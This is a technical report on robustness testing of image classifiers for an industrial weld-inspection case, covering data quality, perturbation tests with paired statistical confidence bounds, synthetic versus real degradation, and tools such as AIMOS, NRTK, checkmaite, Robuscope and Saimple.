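A good requirement is of little use if the test images don't match it, and ensuring that they do is mainly the data engineer's responsibility. Under AMLAS, the data should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the welds, relevant images come from the same kind of camera in the same position, and complete data include every weld type and lighting condition in the requirement.

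Balance is easy to get wrong because an average hides rare conditions. AMLAS gives the example of a model for detecting kidney failure whose training data came 93.6% from men. Kuwajima and colleagues suggest fixing the share of each condition in advance. In their example for cars, 40% of the test images show fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights, and each condition has its own required rates of right and wrong answers.

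Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impossible. Shahbeigi and colleagues sort the causes of camera degradation into five groups and list the feasible combinations within each, 252 in total. Combining the groups would give about 80 million. They leave choosing the most critical combinations to future work and have not yet tried their method on a real system. Until someone finds a way to identify the critical combinations, systems and safety engineers have to choose by judgement and record why they left out the rest.

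When defects are rare, a team can have too few defective examples to test the requirement. Confiance AI's *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge* offered 22,851 weld images, but only 500 showed defects. If a team set aside a fifth of the images for testing, it would have about 100 defective welds, and one extra miss would raise the miss rate by about 1 percentage point, which is all the requirement permits. The data engineer has to notice this before the test, because collecting more defects may take months.

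Wrong labels distort test results most when defects are rare. Suppose that 140 of 10,000 welds are defective, and the people labelling them mistake 0.5% of the sound ones for defects. That adds 49 false defects, so about a quarter of the images labelled defective show sound welds. A classifier that judges those 49 correctly will appear to have missed 49 defects. The labelling method also affects the measured error. AMLAS reports a study in which three eye specialists discussed their disagreements instead of taking a majority vote, and the measured errors of the same model fell by 30%. Renault's data include whether an expert or an operator labelled each image, so a data engineer can check whether the two groups label differently.

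Provenance, the record of where each image came from and what happened to it, helps keep test data apart from training data. AMLAS requires separate datasets for development, the developers' own tests and final verification. A random split is not enough, because it can put one photograph of a weld in the training data and another photograph of the same weld, or a blurred copy of the first, in the test data. The model is then tested on an image very similar to one it was trained on, and its result will look too good.

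The Renault records help to prevent this because every artificially altered image carries the identifier of its original. They also include the time of each photograph, which a data engineer could use to reserve whole weeks of production for the final test, although the competition's organisers did not expect the time to be useful.

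## How is a perturbation test run, and how much does its result show?

Engineers can run a perturbation test, such as comparing a component's results on sharp and blurred images, without knowing much about ML. Deciding what the result shows is harder, because the test covers a few thousand images and the component may later process millions.

### The steps of the Confiance.ai process

In the process that Awadid and Robert describe, the engineer first identifies the type of problem, the type of data and the perturbation. For the welds, these are classification, images and Gaussian blur. The engineer then chooses a tool that can handle both the data and the model. The tool blurs the test images, runs the model on them and measures its performance. The engineer compares this with the model's performance on the original images, checks whether any drop is within the permitted loss, and reports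 the result.

Severity levels do not always show how strong a perturbation is. Many tools offer levels from 1 to 5, like those in ImageNet-C, a collection of altered photographs introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018). *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) found that two tools' "Gaussian blur" differed in strength at the same level. One ImageNet-C-style perturbation, which warps an image as if it were printed on rubber, even altered images less at level 3 than at level 2. A test report should therefore give the blur in pixels, as the weld requirement does.

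The engineer also has to decide how to count cases in which the component gives no answer. *Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026) tested three systems that estimate a camera's path from its video. When noise or snow was added to the video, the conventional system, ORB-SLAM2, returned no usable path. The two learned systems always returned a path, though under some perturbations it was often more than 100 metres off. An average error that leaves out the failed runs would make ORB-SLAM2 look better than it is, and leaving out the weld classifier's "unknown" answers would do the same for the classifier.

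If the loss is within the limit, the engineer reports that the model meets the requirement. If the loss is far above the limit, the engineer reports that and stops. If it is slightly above, the engineer may reduce the perturbation until the model passes. Awadid and Robert don't specify how far above the limit counts as slightly.

A failed test still counts as a failure if the engineer reruns it with less blur, but the second result can be useful. If the classifier loses 4 points of accuracy at a blur of 2 pixels and 2 points at 1.5 pixels, the factory might be able to stiffen the camera mount until the blur stays below 1.5 pixels. The engineer should therefore report both results.

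Working downward from the strongest blur also makes a lucky pass more likely, because each new level is another chance for one. The engineer can avoid this by starting with the weakest blur and stopping at the first failure. The test would then overstate how much blur the classifier tolerates only if the classifier passed at the weakest level that truly breaks the limit. At 95% confidence, the chance of that is at most 5%.

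Awadid and Robert also suggest measuring the loss at every level down to almost zero, whatever the limit. This takes longer, but it catches cases in which a stronger perturbation is easier to handle. In Thomas and colleagues' experiments, one learned system's error fell from 111.9 metres in the weakest simulated rain to 87.9 metres in the strongest. The classifier could therefore pass at a blur of exactly 2 pixels and still fail at a weaker one.

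### A drop of 2.6 points that does not meet a 3-point limit

In a hypothetical test, the factory runs its classifier on 2,000 labelled images and on copies blurred by 2 pixels. The classifier is right on 1,920 of the originals (96%) and 1,868 of the copies (93.4%). Its accuracy drops by 2.6 percentage points, which is less than the permitted 3. The classifier therefore passes under Awadid and Robert's process, which compares the measured loss with the limit.

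But the weld requirement also demands 95% confidence, and another 2,000 images would give a slightly different drop. To find out how different, the engineer counts how the classifier did on both versions of each image:

| | Right on the blurred copy | Wrong on the blurred copy |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | 1,850 | 70 |
| Wrong on the original | 18 | 62 |

The drop comes entirely from the 88 images whose result changed. Blur turned 70 right answers wrong and 18 wrong answers right, a net loss of 52 right answers.

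Medical researchers face the same problem when they give each patient two treatments and want to show that the new one is not much worse. Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values*, give the formula for this case. If b is the share of images that became wrong, c is the share that became right and n is the number of images, then the drop is b − c, and its standard error, which measures how much the drop would typically vary from one test to another, is

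√[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n]

For the welds, b is 0.035, c is 0.009 and n is 2,000, so the standard error is about 0.47 percentage points. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the drop plus 1.645 standard errors, or 2.6 + 0.77 ≈ 3.4 points. This is above the limit, so the test has not shown that the classifier meets the requirement. It hasn't shown that the classifier breaks it either, since the true drop could be below 2 points.

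The engineer has to keep the results for each image to do this calculation. With only the two accuracy figures, the engineer would have to treat the originals and copies as unrelated sets, and the upper bound would rise to about 3.8 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the paired calculation for comparing two language models on the same questions, because it makes the comparison more precise without requiring more testing.

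If the same shares of results changed, the factory would need to test about 7,300 images to bring the upper bound down to 3 points. Even then, if the true drop is 2.6 points, about half of all tests of that size would measure a larger drop and fail. For an 80% chance of passing, the factory would need about 16,700 images. Miller recommends doing this calculation, called a power analysis, before the test. It may show that improving the classifier is cheaper than collecting more images. For example, if the true drop were 2 points and the same share of results changed, about 2,700 images would be enough for an 80% chance of passing.

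*TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing medical AI, describes McNemar's test, a better-known method for paired results. It checks whether the two sets of results differ at all, but the engineers need to know whether the drop could exceed the limit. For the 2,000 welds, the test would find overwhelming evidence that blur does some harm, which was never in doubt. With a small sample, its result can also be falsely reassuring. If the factory tested only 100 images, and blur turned four correct results wrong and one wrong result correct, McNemar's test would find no significant difference. Yet the upper bound on the drop would be about 6.6 points, more than twice the limit.

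### When the images are related or the team can choose its results

The formula works only if the images are independent. Suppose the 2,000 images show only 500 different welds, with four photographs of each, and blur always affects all four in the same way. The factory then has only 500 independent results, the standard error doubles, and the upper bound rises to about 4.1 points. Miller found a larger effect in a real reading test with many questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the one that ignored the grouping. A data engineer can prevent this mistake by recording which images show the same weld or come from the same batch, so that the analysis can group them.

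A team that tests several levels of blur doesn't need a stricter standard at each level if the classifier must pass at all of them. If the classifier truly breaks the limit at any level, it has at most a 5% chance of passing at that level, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing overall.

If a team can choose which results count, a pass is more likely to be due to luck. Suppose a team tries 20 unrelated perturbations, each of which truly causes a loss exactly at the limit. The classifier has about a 64% chance of passing at least one of them by luck. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, corrects for this by counting every comparison, including any the user might prefer not to report. Retraining the model after each failure and testing it again on the same images also makes a lucky pass more likely, which is another reason to keep the images for the final test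 separate.

Even a faultless calculation applies only to the blur that the engineer chose, not to the worst change that an attacker could find.

### Missed defects

Of the 2,000 welds in the hypothetical test, 200 are defective. The classifier misses 10 of them in the original images and 22 in the blurred copies. The share of missed defects therefore rises by 6 percentage points, from 5% to 11%, which is more than the 1 percentage point the requirement permits.

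Overall accuracy hides most of this, since the 12 extra misses account for only 0.6 of the 2.6 points.

This failure is also much clearer than the result for overall accuracy. Suppose that blur made the classifier miss 14 defects it had caught before and catch two it had missed. The same formula gives a standard error of about 2 points, so even the lower bound on the increase is about 2.8 points. (With so few changes the formula is only approximate. Hengelbrock and colleagues describe a more careful method, by the statisticians Nam and Tango, that has become standard.)

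Defects also make up 10% of the test images, compared with about 1.4% on the line. The requirement covers images from the line camera, so the engineer should weight the results to match the line's defect rate. This reduces the drop from 2.6 to about 2.3 points and the upper bound from 3.4 to just over 3.0, still slightly above the limit.

Medical researchers already use separate limits for different kinds of error. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* compares AI with human readers on the share of cancers they find and the share of healthy cases they correctly clear, and allows the AI to be at most 5 percentage points worse on each.

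Summary scores make the problem worse. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe a common robustness score, which is accuracy on perturbed data divided by accuracy on the original data. The weld classifier would get a high score of 0.973, but so would a classifier whose accuracy fell from 60% to 58.4%.

*Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models* (Schwerdtner, Greßner et al., 2020) proposes estimating the damage that errors cause instead of only counting them. For its weld competition, Confiance AI set the cost of a missed defect at 3,000 and that of a false alarm at 30. At those costs, the errors on the original images would cost 32,100 and those on the blurred copies 69,300, so the cost more than doubles while accuracy falls by 2.6 points. The weakness of this method is that the result depends heavily on the costs somebody chooses.

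If the classifier had missed no additional defects and no results had changed, the formula would give a standard error of zero, even though the factory could not be certain of the result. The factory can instead calculate an upper bound. If blur makes the classifier miss a share p of defective welds that it would otherwise catch, the chance of seeing no such miss among n welds is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which is therefore the upper bound at 95% confidence.

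For 200 defective welds, the bound is 1.5 percentage points, above the permitted 1. To meet that limit, the factory would need to test about 300 defective welds with no new misses. With only 100, even a test with no new misses could not rule out a rise of 3 points.

### Testing without labels

Labelling thousands of images is expensive. Metamorphic testing reduces this work by checking whether a model's outputs for related inputs are consistent, without checking whether they are correct. In the simplest case, the model should give an image the same label before and after blurring.

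Other relations require the output to change in a particular way. *CAISAR* (2022) describes how AIMOS, the Confiance.ai tool, tested 45 neural networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. If an engineer mirrors the situation, so that the other aircraft approaches from the left instead of the right, the advice should be mirrored too. Nobody had to work out the best advice for any situation, because the test only checked for this symmetry. The networks departed from it slightly but noticeably.

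In the weld test, the relation "same label after blur" would flag the 88 images whose result changed. It would miss the 62 that the classifier got wrong both times, and it would count the 18 improvements as failures. A classifier that labelled every weld as sound would pass. Engineers also have to check that the relation holds. If they shift an image so far that the crack leaves the frame, for example, the label should change.

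Within these limits, engineers can work out the most that accuracy could have dropped without having labels, because it cannot drop by more than the share of outputs that change. If blur changed the classifier's answer on 2% of a day's 10,000 images, accuracy across all 10,000 would drop by at most 2 percentage points.

In the weld test, 4.4% of the answers changed, which is too many to show that the drop in accuracy is below 3 points. But experts could then inspect only those 88 images to find the 70 that became wrong and the 18 that became right, and the factory could calculate the drop and its standard error without any other labels. A test with 16,700 images would require about 730 labels. To measure accuracy itself, or the share of defects that the classifier misses, the factory would also need labels for images whose answers did not change.

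### Combined perturbations

A classifier that handles blur, a shift and bad light separately may fail when they occur together, but checking even a small set of combinations requires many tests. Three perturbations at six levels each, where level 0 means no change, give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 tests. One uses the original images, 15 use a single perturbation, 75 use two and 125 use all three. With 2,000 images, the classifier would run 432,000 times.

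*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) proposes running only the 91 tests with at most two perturbations and predicting the results of the other 125. This cuts the number of runs by 58%.

The simplest prediction assumes that the perturbations act independently. If a model is right on 90% of images with one perturbation, 80% with another and 70% with a third, it should be right on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% of images with all three. Engineers can check this assumption by using the single-perturbation results to predict the results of the 75 tests with two perturbations. For each test, they square the difference between the predicted and measured results and divide it by the variance that chance alone would produce. If the perturbations are independent, the sum of these values follows a chi-squared distribution. A sum too large for this distribution means that the perturbations are not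 independent.

This version of independence will often fail simply because multiplying the accuracies counts the classifier's ordinary errors twice. For example, the weld classifier is right on 96% of the original images. If two perturbations had no effect at all, its accuracy would stay at 96%, but multiplying would predict 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%.

Arif and colleagues therefore also train a second, much smaller model, a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees. They train it on the tests with at most two perturbations to predict how likely the original model is to be right at each combination of levels.

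They tried this on five tasks: recognising handwritten digits, the contents of small photographs, objects in driving scenes, and traffic signs, and judging whether two written questions mean the same thing. For each task they also ran all 216 tests to check the predictions. More than 90% of the predictions were within 10 percentage points of the true accuracy. The error in average accuracy across groups of tests was below 7% overall, but it was largest, at up to 10.9 points, when all three perturbations were at level 3 or higher.

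To save more runs, Arif and colleagues processed the images in batches of 100 and ended a test once the results had settled. Together, the two methods reduced the number of runs by 62% to 83% on four tasks, but on the language task stopping early saved nothing beyond the original 58%.

An error of several points is too large to show whether a classifier meets a 3-point limit, and stopping when results have stabilized doesn't guarantee 95% confidence. TestifAI is more useful for deciding what to test. If it predicts that the weld classifier does worst with moderate blur, a large shift and dim light, the test engineer can run that combination on all the images and calculate a proper upper bound.

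The method learns from pairs of perturbations, so it can also miss a failure that occurs only when three are combined. Arif and colleagues found that adding a modest number of tests with three perturbations improved the predictions, so engineers who suspect such a failure should run some of these tests.

Some combinations produce images that no camera would take. Arif and colleagues tried to filter these out using a score that measures how much a set of altered images differs from the originals. For driving scenes, images with a score up to about 0.06 generally looked valid. But among the small photographs, images with the same score could be recognisable or unrecognisable. The researchers conclude that choosing the cut-off requires expertise in the application, such as a systems engineer's knowledge of the production line.

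### Do synthetic perturbations match real ones?

All of these calculations use images altered by software. They can show how the classifier handles a Gaussian blur of 2 pixels, but however many altered images are tested, they can't show whether it handles blur from a shaking camera equally well.

The most encouraging evidence comes from road scenes. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street photograph as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They compared the models' scores on synthetically altered photographs with their scores on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The correlation, averaged over all the alterations, was 0.759, where 1 would be perfect.

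Agnihotri and colleagues concluded that researchers don't need to go out and photograph bad conditions. That goes too far, because the results for individual conditions varied widely:

| Synthetic alteration | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. This suggests that some of the agreement between synthetic and real results has little to do with imitating the weather, and that better models may do better on most difficult images. Synthetic snow worked best even though it didn't look much like real snow, so looking at the images is a poor way to judge whether a perturbation is realistic enough.

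A correlation between models also doesn't show how much accuracy a factory's own classifier will lose. The correlation could be perfect even if every model lost twice as much accuracy in real fog as in synthetic fog. It helps a team choose between models, but a safety engineer who has to check a 3-point limit needs to know the size of the loss.

A perturbation test can even lead to the wrong choice of model. Thomas and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the road-scene study, compared DPVO and DROID-SLAM, two learned systems for tracking a camera's path. DPVO was more accurate in 30 of 43 comparisons with simple image alterations, but DROID-SLAM was more accurate in all 33 comparisons with alterations that took the depth of the scene into account.

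They then used real recordings to check a third set of alterations, which combined two effects, such as rain and reduced contrast. The synthetic tests favoured DROID-SLAM in all three conditions. On the real recordings, DROID-SLAM did better in rain and in winter, but DPVO did better in evening light, by 10.85 metres. Thomas and colleagues suggest that changing brightness and contrast leaves out headlights, uneven light, camera noise and automatic exposure. They had only one real recording per condition, on different routes, so the route may explain part of the reversal.

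The evidence on blur is less direct but mostly discouraging. *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (2023) compares how image classifiers rank under realistic lens blurs and under the standard synthetic defocus blur. The average agreement between the rankings was only 0.276, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

*Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis* (2026) reports that software for removing blur from photographs left a lot of blur behind when it was trained on Gaussian blur of the same size as real lens blur. Removing blur is a different task from classifying welds, but the experiment shows that matching the width of the blur is not enough to make it realistic. Becker and colleagues likewise warn that a model that can handle Gaussian blur may still fail on motion blur or defocus. They also found that faults in real cameras and electronics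 can cause abrupt failures unlike those in standard synthetic tests.

Gaussian blur may resemble the blur from vibration more than the blur from a lens defect, but that depends on how the camera mount moves, which a test on synthetic images cannot show.

One possible check is to compare the altered images with real ones. *CrowdCC* (2026), a set of tests for software that counts people in crowds, adjusts its synthetic rain and snow until certain image statistics fall within the range found in real bad weather. According to the paper, this checks only appearance, not whether the same models do well in real weather. Comparing the sharpness scores of synthetic and real weld images has the same limitation. A mismatch would reveal a problem with the synthetic blur, but a match wouldn't prove that the classifier reacts the same way to both.

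The alternative is to create the condition physically. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) reports an experiment in which images were photographed in a studio with different lighting and camera settings. Existing digital alterations did not cover the changes this produced. Real images cost more, however. *Toward Generalizable Deblurring* (2026) describes collections of real blurred photographs as authentic but expensive and limited in range, since nobody can photograph every strength and direction of blur in every scene.

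A factory has an advantage here, because it needs to cover only one camera and one production line. It could photograph the same 300 welds with the line stopped and with the mount vibrating as much as the requirement allows, then add synthetic blur to the still images and compare the classifier's results on all three sets. With 300 welds, the standard error of the drop would be about 1.2 points. If real vibration caused a drop of 10 points and synthetic blur a drop of 2.6, the factory would detect the difference, but it could easily miss the difference if real vibration caused a drop of only 4.

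## Which tools are made for systems, test and data engineers?

Several organisations now make robustness tools for engineers who don't build models. The French programme Confiance.ai produced a set for industry. The US defence department funds others through its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) programme. These include NRTK, HEART (a library of attacks) and checkmaite (which runs several of the other tools). Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, offers an online check called Robuscope, and the French company Numalis sells an analysis tool called Saimple.

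| Tool | What the user supplies | What the tool returns | What the user still has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMOS | A model, test data, an alteration and the expected response | How often the model responds as expected | Which response is right for the application |
| Chiru | A model, code to connect it, and test data | Graphs of performance under noise and blur | How to write that code |
| NRTK | Images and camera settings | Altered images | Python and the camera's optics |
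| checkmaite | A connected model, data, a performance measure, a range of perturbations and a threshold | A report of performance at each level | Python and a justified threshold |
| HEART | A connected model and images | Altered images that may fool the model | Which attacks are a realistic threat |
| Robuscope | The model's predictions and the right answers | A report on errors and confidence | What each kind of error costs |
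| Saimple | A model file and a range of changes | An analysis of the whole range and an audit report | Which range matters in operation |

Most of the knowledge in the last column is about the product, and systems and test engineers probably already have it. The main exception is programming.

### What AIMOS found in welds and aircraft

CEA-List, a French public research institute, developed AIMOS for Confiance.ai. It automates metamorphic testing, so the user only has to pick an alteration to the input and specify how the model's output should respond. Awadid and Robert match its image alterations to physical causes. For example, they match one kind of noise to electrical interference, another to heat, and missing pixels or lines to a failing sensor. An engineer who knows how the camera can fail can therefore choose a test without knowing how the classifier works.

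CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?* describes two industrial cases. In one, for Renault, AIMOS generated weld images with different focus and exposure, and the team ranked several classifiers by how stable their answers were. CEA-List doesn't state what limits the team set for the disturbances.

The published results are more detailed for the second case, the 45 collision-avoidance networks supplied by Airbus. When AIMOS mirrored the direction of approach, 42 networks gave the mirrored advice more than 95% of the time, but the other three did so only 60% to 70% of the time. *CAISAR* reports 89.7% agreement when the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and between 95.3% and 99.8% when it was one of the four kinds of turn. These five figures average about 96%, so a team that looked only at the average could have kept the three networks that were inconsistent in about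 a third of cases.

The test engineer found this by assuming that the task is symmetrical between left and right, without needing to know anything about the networks. Right-of-way rules treat left and right differently when aircraft converge, so a systems engineer who knows aviation still has to confirm that the advice is supposed to ignore those rules.

Awadid and Robert list six other components. One is the graphical tool Chiru. Two others add noise through Python scripts and can handle time series, such as the sales figures behind a demand forecast. A fourth measures how much accuracy drops as synthetic corruptions get stronger, and a fifth runs attacks from ART. The last one tests watermarks that prove who owns a model, which has little to do with robustness.

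At least three of the components can apply Gaussian blur, so the engineer also has to choose between them. The strength of the blur can differ between tools, so the chosen one is worth checking on an image that is half black and half white. After a blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, the brightness across the edge should rise from 16% to 84% of its full range over about 4 pixels. This check takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of ML.

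SystemX, a research institute that worked with nearly 50 partners in the Confiance.ai programme, calls the programme's whole method proven and validated on industrial cases (*IA de confiance*, 2025). Outsiders cannot check whether this holds for robustness, because the detailed results of those cases are confidential.

### NRTK: from camera settings to a performance curve

NRTK alters images by simulating the camera. The US software company Kitware built it partly on pyBSM, a Python package that models how light travels through the air and the lens and becomes pixel values. Users can set the focal length, the aperture, the size of the sensor's pixels and the distance to the target. Version 1.0 became the stable release on April 30, 2026, according to the NRTK (2026) documentation. Kitware's *NAML 2026* (2026) describes the intended use, in which a test engineer has to verify claims about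 a model without seeing the model or its training data.

With physical units, a systems engineer can enter a measured vibration almost directly. Suppose the weld camera has pixels 5 micrometres wide and a 25-millimetre lens, and hangs 250 millimetres above the weld. Each pixel covers an angle equal to its width divided by the focal length, which is 0.0002 radians. At 250 millimetres, this angle spans 0.05 millimetres of metal, which matches the 20 pixels per millimetre in Renault's images. If vibration typically moves the camera's aim by 0.1 millimetres on the weld, the engineer enters a jitter of 0.1 / 250 = 0.0004 radians. This jitter equals 2 pixels, the blur in the weld requirement. NRTK's *Demonstrating Visual Focus Perturbations* uses the same conversion for a lens that is out of focus.

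The engineer would also have to replace NRTK's default camera settings, since its examples mostly use aerial images. According to Kitware's *Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK)*, the simulated jitter produces Gaussian blur, so the physical units justify the amount of blur but don't show that it is realistic.

The same arithmetic can catch mistakes. In an NRTK tutorial, a camera with a focal length of 4 metres photographs a tank from 9,000 metres. The text gives the pixel size as 8 millimetres, but the code uses 8 micrometres. At 8 micrometres, each pixel covers 0.000008 × 9,000 / 4 = 0.018 metres of ground, close to the 0.019 metres that the tutorial estimates from the photograph. At 8 millimetres, each pixel would cover 18 metres, much more than the tank's width of 3.19 metres. An engineer who works with cameras is probably more likely to notice the error than an ML engineer. Several other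 settings in the tutorial carry the comment "guess", including the share of light that passes through the optics.

NRTK's *Demonstrating Resolution and Noise Transformations* plots YOLOv11's performance against a physical setting, the width of the sensor's pixels. YOLOv11 is a model that draws boxes around objects in photographs.

The demonstration uses a single drone photograph. The developers don't know the exact camera, so the software estimates the lens and sensor from the image's scale and an assumed altitude of 75 metres. People in the photograph are about 58 pixels tall, and the developers assume they are 1.7 metres tall, so each pixel covers about 2.9 centimetres.

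YOLOv11 detects 5 people, 15 cars, 2 trucks and a motorcycle in the original photograph, and the developers use these 23 detections as the correct answers. NRTK then simulates 30 cameras that differ only in pixel width, from 20 to 200 micrometres. Wider pixels each cover more ground, so a person is only a tenth as many pixels tall at 200 micrometres as at 20.

The developers run YOLOv11 on each simulated photograph and calculate its mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones. A detection can count as correct only if the overlap between its box and the reference box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. As a check, they first run the test with the original camera settings, which gives a score of exactly 1.

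The resulting curve generally falls as the pixels get wider. The score for people stays around 0.5 through most of the range, while the score for the motorcycle changes little at first and then drops sharply. With very wide pixels, YOLOv11 also detects buses and traffic lights that it didn't detect in the original.

NRTK's guidance treats a sudden drop in such a curve as more worrying than a steady decline, because a small change in conditions then causes a large loss. A systems engineer can mark the planned camera on the curve to see how close it is to a drop, and can compare cameras this way before buying one.

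The curve shows how often the detector's results on degraded images match its results on the original photograph, not how often they are correct. If YOLOv11 missed a pedestrian in the original, missing the same pedestrian again doesn't count as an error, and finding the pedestrian in a degraded image counts as a false alarm. The motorcycle's curve also covers only one motorcycle. A real test would need many photographs that people have labelled.

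A second curve in the same demonstration is easier to misread. It varies the bit depth, which determines how many levels of brightness the sensor can record. The score is 1 above about 9 or 10 bits and drops significantly below that. The drop probably comes from the simulation, perhaps because the scene fills only part of the simulated sensor's brightness range. The original photograph is a JPEG, which normally stores 8 bits per colour, and YOLOv11 handled it well enough to supply the "right" answers, so the curve is not good evidence that the detector needs something better than an 8-bit camera.

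### How far NRTK's developers trust it

NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the developers had verified that the code calculates the perturbations correctly and gives the same results each time. They were still collecting real degraded images to check how realistic the simulated ones are, and independent validation was also in progress. They warn that applying two perturbations one after the other may not reproduce what happens when both occur at once.

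They recommend NRTK for early screening and for comparing models. They consider it inappropriate as the only validation of a model, for regulatory certification, or for predicting real performance precisely. For safety-critical systems, they want engineers to add data that represent real use. The weld factory could therefore use NRTK to find out which kinds of vibration are worth an expensive test with real images, but not to prove that its classifier meets the 3-point limit.

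This is unusually candid, and some of Kitware's other material is less careful. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* calls the perturbations "validated". *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data* (RichardWebster and Veenhuis) puts the reader in the role of a test engineer certifying a drone's object detector. It explains that synthetic tests complement field data, but it also drafts a sentence for the engineer's report stating that operations above a haze factor of 1.5 would require mitigation or further training. A drone operator can't tell whether the morning's fog is above 1.5, because a haze factor is not a visibility in metres. NRTK's camera settings don't have this problem, because an engineer can look them up or measure them.

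### MAITE, checkmaite and HEART

Testers often need several tools, and *Technologies for Reliable AI Test and Evaluation* (Hamilton, Botkin and colleagues, 2024) points out that these are difficult to combine. MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering) addresses this with standard interfaces for the model, the dataset, the perturbation and the performance measure. Once someone has written a wrapper for each one, every compatible tool can use it. For example, to replace haze with water droplets, the tester changes only the perturbation.

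This could make the work much easier to share. At the weld factory, the ML engineer could write the model wrapper once, and the test engineer could then run every perturbation test. Without that help, getting started is hard. In RichardWebster and Veenhuis's demonstration, the wrappers and a helper function take well over 100 lines of Python, with the same risk of silent mistakes as in ART. For example, YOLOv11 takes colours in the order blue, green, red, while the plotting software uses red, green, blue. According to the NRTK camera demonstration, the detections will be wrong if the detector is given the version meant for display.

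checkmaite puts a simpler layer on top. In OpenTeams' *NRTK Tutorial*, the user supplies a wrapped model, a dataset, a performance measure and a few lines of settings, and receives a report on how performance changes over five levels of blur. OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* lists further functions that suit data engineers, such as finding duplicate images, biases in a dataset, and differences between training data and operational data.

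What the test means still depends on its short list of settings. The tutorial's blur replaces each pixel with the plain average of a square window, and the main setting is the window's width, which can be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 pixels. A 1-pixel window changes nothing, so only four of the five levels are blurred. The standard deviation of a window n pixels wide is √[(n² − 1) / 12], which is 2 pixels for a width of 7. An engineer who wanted the 2-pixel blur in the weld requirement and typed 2 would get a standard deviation of only 0.5 pixels, and the classifier might then pass easily.

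OpenTeams wrongly defines another setting, "step", as the number of levels. It is the gap between levels, so a step of 2 produces five levels between 1 and 10. An engineer who followed the definition and typed 5 would get only two levels, at 1 and 6 pixels, and the 1-pixel level is the unblurred original.

The report also needs a threshold. The tutorial uses an mAP of 0.15, which OpenTeams says it chose arbitrarily, to look relevant beside the results. That is fine for a demonstration with three images, but readers of a finished report can't tell from the threshold alone whether it came from a safety budget or a tutorial. checkmaite also doesn't save the altered images, so a reviewer who doubts the blur has to generate them again.

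HEART offers a selection of ART's attacks, compatible with MAITE, and a web application for people who write little code. It groups the attacks by whether someone could carry them out physically, what kind of change they make, and whether they need access to the model's internals. Test engineers may find this easier than choosing among ART's 74 attacks. However, HEART's documentation describes its users as developers, researchers and evaluators who focus on adversarial ML, so the web application may serve people who already specialize in attacks.

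### Robuscope and Saimple

Robuscope users upload a file with the right answers and the probabilities the model gave to each class, so the tool needs neither the model nor the images. A report appears in the browser within seconds. This would suit a factory that bought its weld classifier from a supplier who won't share the model, as long as the classifier outputs probabilities.

Fraunhofer IKS's *Robuscope* describes four parts of the analysis. The report identifies the classes that the model confuses most often. It measures stability as the gap between the probability of the right answer and the probabilities of the others. It checks calibration, which means that about 90% of the weld labels given with 90% confidence should be right. It also compares thresholds below which the model's answer counts as uncertain. A higher threshold leaves fewer mistakes but sends more welds to a human inspector,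 so the choice depends on how many welds the inspectors can handle.

Robuscope doesn't alter any images, so its stability measure is easy to overinterpret. Suppose classifier A gives the right answer a probability of 95% on a sharp image and 40% on a blurred one, while classifier B gives it 70% and 68%. A looks more stable on the sharp images alone, but blur makes A wrong and hardly affects B. Robuscope can separately analyse predictions that users upload for distorted data, but to test for blur, the engineer needs another tool to blur the images and someone to run the classifier on them.

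Fraunhofer IKS leaves the final interpretation to the user. Its example is from quality control, where confusing two kinds of defect is fairly harmless if the factory rejects the part either way. A quality engineer can judge this better than most ML engineers.

Saimple needs the model itself. It uses abstract interpretation, which calculates the possible outputs for a whole range of inputs instead of trying the inputs one at a time. Numalis offers it through a web interface or on the customer's own computers, where a supplier's model can stay private (*Saimple, Static Analyzer for AI Validation*). According to the product brochure, *Saimple*, the tool reads models in ONNX, a common file format, offers several kinds of noise, and writes an audit report automatically.

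In *Neural network validation*, Numalis accepts that testing is enough in some cases and recommends formal proof for answering an examiner's objections. The engineer still has to choose the noise and its strength. An automatic report on noise too weak to matter could look as thorough as one on the noise the camera really produces. Numalis sells Saimple, and its product page gives no test results or user trials to support its claim that the tool makes validation easy.

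### Have the intended users tried them?

AIMOS has the best evidence of contact with users. Awadid and Robert report that feedback from industry led the developers to improve it, and CEA-List reported that Renault was planning to add it to its quality control. CEA-List also concludes from the two industrial cases that AIMOS is easy to use, but doesn't describe who ran the tests, how much help they had or how many mistakes they made. The users may well have been ML engineers, since Awadid and Robert's process assigns them this work.

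NRTK's developers count feedback from working test engineers as part of their validation, but they publish no figures and describe community feedback on realism as limited. Hamilton and colleagues wanted user-friendly interfaces, and illustrated them by comparing two models on original and altered images. This comparison shows that the software works, but not whether a newcomer could use it. The descriptions of HEART and Robuscope don't mention user trials. These tools may suit engineers outside ML very well, but so far the support for that is mostly what their developers intended.

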